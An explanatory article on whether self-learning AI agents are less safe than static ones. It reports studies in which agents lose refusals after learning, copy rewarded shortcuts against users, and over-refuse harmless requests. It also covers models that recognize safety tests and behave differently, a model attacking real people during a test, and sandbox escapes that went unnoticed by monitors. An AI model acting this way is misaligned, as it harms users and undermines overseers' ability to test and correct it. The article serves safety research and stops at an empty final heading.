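# Whether self-learning AI systems are inherently less safe than static systems

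## What static and self-learning systems are, and what is in dispute

A self-learning AI system keeps changing its own behaviour after release, based on what it encounters in use. In a static system, the weights (the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it responds), stored memory and tools stay the same until people replace them. Most widely used AI products have been static, or nearly so, and the usual methods of testing AI developed around them. The exceptions are mostly language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. Some of these agents keep notes on past jobs, write new tools for themselves or retrain on their own results. Engineers, regulators and AI safety researchers disagree about whether self-learning systems are inherently more dangerous, are only harder to check, or seem worse mainly because the available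 tests suit static systems.

### Training, weights and release

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The model makes a prediction about an example, a program measures the error, and every weight moves a small step in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In symbols, the new weights are w − η∇L(w), where w is the current weights, L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the size of the step. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times on text. They then run further rounds, often using human ratings, that teach the model to decline harmful requests, among other things. After that they stop training, and the software that runs the model reads the weights without changing them.

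*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the system is frozen before evaluation, users get the same system that evaluators tested.

A frozen model can still follow a correction that a user made five minutes ago, because the earlier conversation is part of the input for the next reply. That text normally disappears when the conversation ends, so following the correction doesn't count as learning here. The distinction is less clear for an agent that keeps a single conversation running for weeks.

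### Four things an agent can change

An agent has more parts than its model. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe it as a bundle of four: A = (model, memory, tools, workflow). Each task i leaves behind a record τ of what the agent did and some feedback r, and an update rule f turns the old agent into the next one:

A(i+1) = f(A(i), τ(i), r(i))

Designers choose f to maximize total utility over many tasks. They usually define utility by how well the agent performs those tasks, so the formula includes safety only if they add it.

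Changing the model means changing its weights. In Absolute-Zero, one of the methods that Shao and colleagues examined, a single model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them, and trains on the results. Changing the memory leaves the weights as they are. The agent saves past attempts, or lessons drawn from them, and the software gives the model the relevant ones when a similar task comes up. An agent changes its tools when it writes a small program for one job and keeps it for later ones, or when it fetches code that strangers have published. Workflow is the order of steps and the division of labour, sometimes among several agents. A system named AFlow writes the workflow as code and searches for variants that score better.

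This division is now fairly standard. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses nearly the same four parts, and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) repeats them. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) uses only two parts, the weights and everything stored around them, including the harness, which is the software that connects a model to files and tools. Some agents change both parts.

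Writers disagree on whether a change in stored memory counts as learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it doesn't, because a chatbot that recalls a user's name is looking something up and its weights haven't changed. The distinction matters because people can delete a harmful stored document, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Shao and colleagues count memory as a pathway of change in its own right. So do Subramani, Arike and colleagues in their series of posts, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. They call an agent a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment", a definition that already covers the plain text files where coding agents save instructions and lessons.

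The wider definition suits a question about safety better, because an agent with new notes can behave differently from the agent that passed the tests, even if its weights stay the same. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent that runs on skill and memory files needs to be evaluated again once those files have changed, even if it was trustworthy last month. The Oxford argument concerns how hard a bad change is to undo, which also matters a great deal. From here on, "self-learning" covers changes to either weights or memory, and "weights" or "memory" is specified where only one is meant.

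### How often, how far and how readably

Systems also differ in how often they change and who has to approve the changes. At one extreme, a developer releases a model once and never changes it. Under gated updating, developers collect feedback, train a new version and release it only after testing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, classes both as "learned AI", because the system is static while it operates and each new version goes through safety assurance. Its other category, "learning AI", covers systems that change in the operating environment. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of such a system, so any assurance has to cover the learning process.

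Many systems fall between static and self-learning. Cursor Tab, a code-completion product, took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a model and collect the data for its next update, according to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026). At that pace there are still separate versions, but a person would have to review each one very quickly.

The total amount of learning can be the same anywhere on this scale. A developer who retrains every month on user feedback may change the weights as much in a year as a system that updates after every conversation. Gated updating adds a person who tests each update and can reject it, and much of the dispute is about that person's role.

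*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the series by Subramani and colleagues, draws two more distinctions. Updates are unbounded if they can carry an agent arbitrarily far from the version that was extensively tested before release, and bounded if something limits how far they can go. Updates also differ in how readable they are. A person or another model can read a text file of lessons to see what the agent has learned, but can learn very little from inspecting a few million altered weights. Subramani and colleagues treat both distinctions as matters of degree and expect every risk they discuss to be much worse when updates are both unbounded and hard to read.

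Whether a system learns through memory or through weight changes doesn't determine how readable or bounded its learning is, so memory isn't always the safer option. Some memory systems store numerical activations that no one can read, and a text memory can grow without limit. A developer can also restrict weight changes to a small region around the tested version, which leaves them opaque but bounded.

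### Risk and assurance

People in this debate often confuse risk with assurance. Risk is how likely a system is to cause harm, and how much harm, regardless of what anyone knows about it. Assurance is justified confidence, from tests or proofs, that the risk is acceptably low. The FAA similarly defines safety assurance as the activities and artefacts that justify calling the risks acceptable.

Suppose a coding assistant passes its tests, and then one copy is frozen while another learns from its users for six months. If nothing the second copy learns happens to affect safety, the two copies are equally risky, but there is less assurance about the second because the test report describes only its former state. A frozen system can also have good assurance and high risk if thorough testing happened to miss a flaw, and it will keep both until the flaw surfaces.

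Safety engineers often argue that a system is safe by writing an assurance case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), a study with an aviation application, warns that learning in operation can invalidate a case that assessors had already accepted. The aircraft may be just as safe as before, even though the case for its safety no longer holds.

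### Three positions

One camp holds that learning brings hazards of its own. Shao and colleagues, whose experiments found safety losses along all four pathways, list four features that in their view set these hazards apart. These are that risks emerge over time, that the agent can generate vulnerabilities without any attacker, that developers have little control over the data it learns from, and that every part that can change is another place where something can go wrong. The first is partly a complaint about tests that examine a single snapshot, but the other three concern the system itself. The point about data looks like the central one, because somebody chooses the examples in ordinary training, while customers and circumstances determine them in use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds the possibility that an agent's goals shift after release, and lists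 this separately from the weakening of pre-release tests. Even Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent advocates of learning from experience, accept in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that it will increase certain safety risks, partly because long-running agents leave people fewer chances to step in. That reason has as much to do with autonomy as with learning.

On the second view, learning systems are only harder to assess. The robotics paper *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) explains that traditional assurance assumes assessors have the system in its final form before release, whereas an adaptive system settles its behaviour only later, in operation. Stephanie Chan makes a similar point about current AI in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, where she says that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single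 static base model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative mostly takes this view too, in a post that describes a test report as having a half-life. However, hardly anyone argues that assessment is the only problem. The same Oxford post describes a coding assistant that gradually stops refusing dangerous requests because users reward it for saying yes, which is a hazard whether or not an evaluator notices.

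The third position is that static systems look safer than they are, because methods for examining changing systems are underdeveloped and methods for examining fixed ones overstate their safety. Its clearest proponents come from medicine. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argue that the choice between "locked" and "adaptive" algorithms misses the central risks of medical AI. Those risks come from shifts in the patients a system sees, changes in how symptoms relate to outcomes, and instability in the models, all of which can affect locked algorithms too. Babic and colleagues want regulators to prioritize continuous monitoring over advance plans for algorithm changes. Behdin and colleagues go further and deny that fixed systems are a viable safer alternative. The robotics paper also gives this position some support, since traditional assurance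 makes a second assumption, that engineers can predict all operating conditions in advance, which fails even for static systems when the world changes.

The other half of the third position, that better methods would close the gap, is a forecast about research. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) says design-time checks are likely to be insufficient for systems that learn, and calls for investment in verification that adapts with them. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) classifies adaptations by their effect on the safety case, from those where designers fix the case in advance to those where it must be argued afresh from real-time data. It attributes the uncertainty about the safety of the latter kind to limits in assessment methods. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics, sits between the second camp and the third. In *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), on the website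 Robohub, Winfield wrote that learning invalidates any certification, but also that assuring systems that learn is "hard but not intractable". Winfield thought the opacity of neural networks might well be intractable and suggested avoiding them, but today's agents use them. Nine years later the Oxford post listed four possible remedies, including limits on drift and continuous certification, and called none of them fully developed. That is slow progress for a gap that is supposed to be temporary, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because Winfield also thought the research effort was far too small.

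### What "inherently" could mean

Much of the disagreement is about what "inherently" means. If "inherently less safe" means that every learning system is less safe than every static one, the claim is false. A static system with a serious defect is more dangerous than a learning thermostat that can shift its settings by two degrees. The claim is also false if it means that every learning system is less safe than a frozen copy of itself. Silver and Sutton describe an agent that learns to work around broken hardware, while a fixed copy continues to operate as before.

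A more sensible reading is that learning makes systems less safe on average, all else equal. This is an empirical claim, but it is hard to decide what to hold equal. A well-tested frozen copy of a system loses little by not learning if its environment never changes, but it may lose a lot if the environment does change. The comparison shifts again if developers replace it with a new, tested version every month. This reading also doesn't distinguish the camps, because poor assurance can itself cause harm, since operators who can't see a fault will fix it late. Someone who thinks learning systems are only harder to assess could therefore still agree that they do more damage on average.

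The third reading asks whether a learning system would still be less safe if an assessor knew each system's exact risk at every moment but couldn't change the system. Those who believe in special hazards have to answer yes, at least for many systems, because they expect risk to rise more as an agent learns than it would in a frozen copy. Those who believe the problem is assessment alone have to answer no, since the assessor would already know the risk. The third camp also answers no, and expects that such exact measurements would reveal a static system's risk changing whenever the world does, which nobody currently monitors. The second and third camps disagree about whether engineers can ever measure risk nearly this well.

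Nobody has a direct test of whether self-learning systems are inherently less safe than static ones. The closest substitute is an experiment in which researchers give a system the same safety test before and after it learns, and also give the test to a frozen copy working under the same conditions.

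## Why test results say less about a system that keeps changing

A safety test measures how a system behaves on the day of the test. Whether the result still applies a month later depends on how the system has changed since. Developers usually train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it, and then release it. They freeze it before evaluation so that the model they release is the same one they tested.

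### What the freeze step does

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a government institute would test a static model. The institute receives a model M from a developer, tests it and reports on its abilities and risks, and the developer then releases the same M. The report stays valid until the developer releases a new version, which the institute can also test. If M keeps learning after release, users get M on the first day and then a series of slightly different models that the institute has never seen.

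Freezing the model helps only if the people relying on the test control the model. Many companies build products on a language model that someone else owns, and the owner may update it without notice (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). A hospital that approved such a product could end up using a version it never approved, even though the product learns nothing from patients.

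### A coding assistant after six months

The Oxford post describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns from its users after release. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known software vulnerabilities, and follows standard guidelines for secure code. Its weights then change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. The post gives three ways the evaluators' report could be wrong six months later.

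One reason is capability drift. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot as part of their ordinary work, and it learns exploitation techniques from them, though nobody intended it to. The test finding of "limited help" therefore no longer holds.

Refusal erosion is another problem. Some users object when CodeBot refuses, and many have a good reason, such as an authorized test of their own company's defences. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns that people who push back are usually legitimate, so it refuses less and less often, even when the person pushing back is an attacker.

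CodeBot might also learn to recognize tests. Evaluators tend to write formal questions and probe systematically, and a system that picks up on those cues could behave more cautiously with evaluators than with customers. Fresh tests would reveal capability drift and refusal erosion, but not this difference in behavior, because CodeBot would act cautiously during the tests and pass them.

Another concern in the post is that constant testing would teach a learning system to pass tests. Evaluators can largely avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it, so nothing the copy learned reaches users. But customers who ran their own tests on the live system would still be training it. Researchers have measured real agents no longer refusing requests they once refused, but CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the post has no figures for how fast any of this would happen.

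### What 3,000 clean trials can support

Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing on any one trial, and evaluators run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The probability of a clean run like that is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a clean run very unlikely, so evaluators can rule out every p for which the probability is below 5%. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

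(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, evaluators who see no failures in 3,000 trials can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time.

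A product that handles a million requests a day could fail almost 1,000 times daily and still be within the bound. Supporting a claim of "below one in a million" would take three million clean trials. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 630. But the bound is only a ceiling, so the true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

### What remains after an update

If the system then updates itself once, the 3,000 trials place no mathematical limit on the new version's failure rate, because they all sampled the old version. Evaluators can apply the old result to the new version only by assuming some link between the two.

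A limit on how far behaviour can move would provide the link. Say an update can turn a safe response into a harmful one on at most a share δ of inputs. The new failure rate is then at most

3/n + δ

If δ is 1%, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000, but if δ is 1 in 10,000, it rises only to 1.1 in 1,000. δ therefore has to be about as small as the failure rate that people care about, which is a strict requirement when the failures are rare and catastrophic.

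It also matters which version the limit is measured from. If each update can move behaviour by up to δ from the previous version, k updates can move it by up to kδ, so a hundred updates of 1 in 10,000 each bring the bound back to 11 in 1,000. If engineers measure the limit from the tested version instead, the total change stays within δ however long the system goes on learning.

It is hard to get a trustworthy value for δ. Keeping the weights close to their old values isn't enough, because a small change in weights can have a large effect on particular responses. Sampling doesn't help much. By the rule of three, evaluators who wanted to show that two versions differ on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs would need about 30,000 matched trials with no differences. With the same effort, they could run the original test on the new version ten times. A useful limit mostly has to come from the system's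 design, as it does for a controller whose output stays within a fixed range whatever it learns.

The alternative is to repeat the trials for every new version. At 3,000 trials per version, a developer who releases monthly needs 36,000 trials a year to support the same claim each time. Daily updates need about 1.1 million, and a two-hour cycle like Cursor Tab's needs about 13 million. A system that updated after every conversation would need 3,000 test conversations for each real one. If each trial takes an agent an hour, testing one update takes 3,000 hours of computer time. Repeated testing also creates more chances for a bad version to pass by luck, a risk that statistical methods for approving successive updates try to control.

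Nobody would run the full set of tests after every small change. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, recommends retesting at intervals or when an event calls for it. That is sensible, but between tests the safety claim depends on whatever limit the designers have managed to build in.

### Simulating months of memory

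Even an evaluator with an unlimited budget would have trouble creating the right tests for an agent with a long memory. Developers can already use automated tools to test a model in thousands of scenarios, but before release the agent's memory is empty or artificial. After release, it may fill up with months of work.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that evaluators would find it harder to reproduce the chain of causes inside an agent's memory than to generate a memory of the same size. An agent might note in March that a client dislikes delays, skip a check in April to avoid one, hear no complaint, and by June have a standing note to skip the check. Each entry depends on what the agent did earlier and how people reacted, so producing a realistic June memory takes something like three months of realistic work.

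Developers could instead test snapshots of the agent at intervals after release, which is expensive, or test it without the memory and hope the results still apply when the memory is present. Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that testing without the memory will be enough for agents that learn in text and within tight enough limits. For other agents, they expect behavioural tests to be less dependable than they are now.

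### Safety measures that no longer come last

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of the process, so little happens afterwards that could undo that training. Subramani and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage. A system that learns in use loses this advantage because everything it learns from customers comes after the safety training. If this learning changes weights, it changes the same weights that the safety training changed.

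The same thing happens to data filtering, where developers remove dangerous material from the training text. Someone can still show that material to a static model, but the model can absorb only a limited amount in one conversation. An agent that keeps what it learns can build up the missing knowledge over time. A malicious user could supply it one item at a time, which is harder to spot than a complete dataset submitted to a company's retraining service.

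Monitoring has a related problem. Suppose a second model scores the agent's actions and blocks suspicious ones. If the agent can see those scores and learn from them, it is in effect training to get past the monitor. Developers would have to keep the agent and the monitor separate, and Subramani and colleagues are unsure how difficult that will be.

None of this is unique to self-learning systems. Anyone can retrain a static model whose weights are available for download, so its developer no longer controls the final round of training. The developer of a learning system can also regain that control by training the system again after it has learned from use. One protocol that the post mentions would give a model a short round of character training (training in the personality and values its developer wants) each day before returning it to service. If the agent stores what it learns as text,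 a filter can check both what it has kept and what people have shown it.

### The same gap in static systems

The 3/n bound also depends on an assumption about the trials, namely that they come from the same range of situations as real use. Suppose that a share q of real requests are of a kind that the tests never covered. The system might fail on every one of them, so the bound for real use is 3/n + q. This has the same form as the bound after an update, and the two combine:

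failure rate in use ≤ 3/n + q + δ

Here q is how much actual use differs from the test, and δ is how far the system's behaviour has moved since the test. Freezing a system sets δ to zero but does not change q. The guarantee is equally weak for a frozen system that gets 1% unfamiliar requests and for a system that gets only familiar requests but may have changed its response to 1% of them.

Kapusta and colleagues reason similarly. They list learning alongside changes in input data and worn sensors, and describe learning as "functionally, internal drift". Their definition of assurance covers a system only "while operating within its defined scope", which is a reasonable condition for a component that does one job. People use general-purpose chatbots for almost anything, so q could be large for a chatbot from the first day.

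### Frozen models that recognize tests

The worst case for q is a model that behaves differently whenever it recognizes a test. Then none of the trials resemble real use, and running more doesn't help. The assistant in the CodeBot story learns this behavior from its users, but frozen models can already recognize tests.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized that it was taking a web research test and decrypted the answers. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several Chinese models can also recognize tests, with Kimi K2.6 scoring 60% on its measure. This ability seems to be increasing. According to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, OpenAI has found that each new generation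 of its models recognizes or suspects tests more often. A set of tests can therefore become less reliable over time even if every model that takes it is frozen.

Recognizing a test only spoils it if the recognition changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is patchier. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published almost nothing about how much the choices changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because an evaluator needs the direction to know whether the test results are too flattering or too harsh.

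*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the decisions of six models in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. SEIKOURI reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% when told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). This suggests that models can fail a test because they guess its purpose wrongly. These tests made the models look less safe than they were, which is better than making them look safer, but we can't assume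 that the next test will err in the same direction.

A smaller experiment did find a case where testing made a model look safer than it was. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the instructions opened with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also revealed what the benchmark measured, and the model may have been responding to that. This could explain the apparent conflict with the finding that merely mentioning a test has no significant effect.

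Models also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as serious evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

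More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of OpenAI's models, describes replaying earlier conversations with real users through a new model before its release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time for GPT-5.4. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance. OpenAI acknowledges that the method works only for misbehaviour common enough to appear in current traffic. Agents that use tools are the hardest case because their behaviour depends on things outside the conversation, such as files and network services. Testing a learning agent would also require reproducing its memory. The developer also needs a version that stays the same throughout the replay,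 which is possible with monthly releases but not with continuous learning.

### Monitoring after release

If tests before release cover less, safety depends more on monitoring the system in use. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

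One of those properties is that models have had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

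AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The results are still striking for models that don't learn in use.

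Learning could even help a little here. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), an earlier AISI report that draws on 25 expert interviews, includes memory among five sources of evidence that overseers can use. An agent that writes its lessons in plain language gives a monitor an extra record to check.

### A looser bound and a higher failure rate

Since δ can't be negative, a learning system never has a tighter guarantee than its frozen copy given the same test evidence and setting. This disadvantage in assurance grows with every update unless something limits the total change or somebody tests the system again.

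A higher bound on a learning system's failure rate doesn't mean that the system fails more often. Suppose the tested version fails once in 5,000 requests, and a copy that keeps learning can come to handle at most 1% of requests differently. After six months, the copy might fail once in 500 requests or once in 50,000. An evaluator who has only the original 3,000 trials and the 1% limit has to report the same upper bound in both cases, 11 failures in 1,000 requests.

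A looser bound means a higher risk only if updates tend to go in a harmful direction. Refusal erosion is a reason to expect that they do, because users prefer a yes and this pushes the system to refuse less. The direction is less clear for capability drift, since the knowledge that helps CodeBot attack a program also helps it find and repair the flaw. Learning can also make a system safer. Subramani and colleagues suggest that developers could retrain a learning agent soon after it misbehaves in a new situation, although they doubt that a method good at teaching new skills will necessarily be good at teaching safe behaviour.

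## How learning from ordinary use weakens trained safeguards

Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether learning tends to make a system behave worse. They gave language-model agents ordinary jobs, such as fixing software bugs or navigating websites, let them learn from the results, and compared how the agents handled dangerous requests before and after. Apart from some tests with booby-trapped code, the researchers didn't try to corrupt what the agents learned. In most experiments, the agents behaved less safely after learning.

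An agent that changes its weights can lose its refusals through catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses behaviour it learned earlier when it trains on something new. An agent that changes only its memory keeps the weights that safety training produced, but before each job it reads notes on how it completed earlier ones. Those notes make it more inclined to act. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this effect execution bias in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*.

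### Forgetting when the weights change

When an agent practises coding, the error that each training step reduces measures only coding, although the same weights also produce its refusals. Let S be a measure of how badly the model handles harmful requests, so that a lower S is safer. Safety training has already pushed S down. If it stopped close to the lowest point, a small change Δw in the weights alters S by approximately

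ΔS ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

Here H describes how S curves around that point. Because the point is a minimum, the right-hand side is never negative, so a small change to the weights either leaves S the same or raises it. Coding practice can therefore weaken refusals even if it contains nothing harmful, because it changes the weights and nothing moves them back.

This argument is idealized, because developers stop safety training before it reaches an exact minimum, and a model with poor safety training could improve by accident. But it suggests why the changes would mostly weaken safeguards.

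Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model sets coding problems and then solves them. Every model gave safe answers less often after self-training, even though its practice problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers also ran the training themselves for 200 steps, testing two models every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually over the whole run.

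The change was starker in SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and practises the parts of tasks it has recently failed. Before this practice, it refused harmful or biased instructions and avoided phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Afterwards, it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites.

The Absolute-Zero results are limited as evidence of forgetting because several of those models began as base models, which haven't been through the later training in which developers teach refusals, so they had less to forget. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) describes a better test on three small models that had been through that training. A self-training method called EVOL-RL lowered the safety scores of Qwen3-4B from 99% to 70%, Gemma 2 2B from 99% to 75%, and Llama 3.2 1B from 96% to 72%. Absolute-Zero had a similar effect.

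The damage seems hard to repair. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute-Zero model a short round of safety training after it had finished learning, and its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still lower than before it began learning.

### Execution bias when only the memory changes

The largest loss of refusals that Shao and colleagues measured occurred without any change to the model's weights. They ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts, on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Chinese coding model. The agent worked through a standard collection of real software bugs three times. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, first without its saved strategies and then with them.

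The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it carries out, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, even though the strategies were notes about fixing bugs. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor managed to carry out the remaining 25% of requests, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in harmful code.

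Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause. In their notation, an agent's response to a request x is

y = π([x; M(x)])

where M(x) is the set of stored notes that the software retrieves for that request, and π is the model, which never changes. They tested seven models. For the web tests, each agent built up its memory from 812 harmless tasks on realistic websites, and then faced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful things to do with a browser. GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

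The rate rose for all seven models on BrowserART and on two other sets of tests, one about web safety and one about household hazards. These 21 increases in 21 comparisons are more convincing than a single rise of six tasks in a hundred, which could be luck. Some of the increases were small, and on the other web tests they ranged from about two to seven percentage points.

GPT-4o's result also puts a lower bound on δ, the share of responses that an update may turn from safe to harmful. Responses to at least 13 of the 100 BrowserART tasks must have changed in this way, so δ was at least 13% on requests of this kind. That is far too large to assume that a test result from before the update still holds after it.

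Harmless notes can contribute, as one of the household requests shows. The request was for a simulated agent to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and then turn the clock on. The agent's memory supplied three notes: concentrate on the objects the task needs, find an object before trying to use it, and don't worry about extra steps if the main ones get done. These are sensible tips for tidying a kitchen, but none of them is about whether to do the job. Notes from harmless jobs rarely cover that, because such jobs give an agent no reason to refuse.

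To check this explanation, three annotators examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, they attributed half of the cases to general procedures and 45% to steps that are safe in some settings but dangerous in others, such as lighting something. They attributed the remaining 5% to formatting, where the notes had helped the agent lay out its plan correctly and complete a harmful task it had previously failed.

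In the household tests, formatting accounted for between 18% and 39% of the cases, depending on the model. In these cases, the agents had passed earlier because they were incompetent, and memory made them more capable without weakening any safeguard. The harm is the same either way, but a safety score that rises when agents are incompetent will exaggerate how much caution they have lost.

Another possibility is that any long addition to the input distracts a model from its safety training. Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing the notes and expanding the agent's standing instructions until the input was as long as before. They used agents that kept adding to their memory as they worked, so the middle column differs slightly from the figures above.

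| Model | Attack success rate before learning | With memory | Same length, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length explains little of the increase on BrowserART. The control isn't quite neutral, because the longer instructions added clarifications and constraints that could have made an agent more careful. In the household tests, Claude did slightly better with the longer instructions than it had at the start. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Agents became less safe as the software retrieved more notes at a time, even though each note was harmless.

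When agents kept learning, their attack success rates rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. But the decline in safety was slow. In the longest run, of more than 800 tasks, the rate for Qwen3-32B on the other web tests rose from about 52% to just over 55%.

Real users also make harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and controlled what the agents stored about them. Agents that stored only records of carrying out these tasks became even less safe. When agents stored refusals, even alongside records of completed harmful tasks, the attack success rate rose much less. But these agents completed fewer ordinary tasks because they had begun to refuse harmless requests.

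Over-refusal is a clue to the mechanism. An agent seems to apply both "refuse" and "carry on" too broadly, and the balance of its notes determines which mistake it makes more often. Adding refusals to its notes therefore makes the agent more cautious without improving its judgement about particular requests.

Harm from memory is at least easy to reverse. When the researchers took the notes away, the models returned roughly to their earlier behaviour.

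### Shortcuts that earned good ratings

Memory can also encourage reward hacking, which is scoring well on the measured goal in a way the designers did not intend. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short case histories for agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each listed past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied what had scored well, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent comforted a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the case histories, none of the models behaved unsafely.

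Because the researchers wrote these histories themselves, the experiment shows how agents respond to a misleading record, but not how often they would build one up on their own. A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service partly addresses the second question. The agent, which ran on Qwen2.5-72B, behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund a few rounds earlier and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

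An operator who tests a model every month has a good chance of catching a gradual decline in its refusals before it goes far. But a single conversation can cause a sudden change, and the agent might then hand out refunds for weeks before the next test.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 11 newer models. Ten of them acted unsafely in 10% to 20% of cases without memory and in 62.5% to 80% with it. In the customer-service cases, GPT-5.2 went from never acting unsafely to always doing so, but its behaviour in the finance cases didn't change.

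The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never acted unsafely in any of the 40 cases, with or without memory. A model can evidently read a record of rewarded shortcuts without following it. Liu and colleagues don't explain why this model did so when ten others didn't, and it did become less safe in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Liu's and Shao's teams are both from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and used the same test design, so Liu's results extend the finding to newer models but don't confirm it independently. Zhao and colleagues, mostly at the Harbin Institute of Technology, provide a more independent check on the general claim that memory weakens safeguards.

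### Flawed tools and filtered refusals

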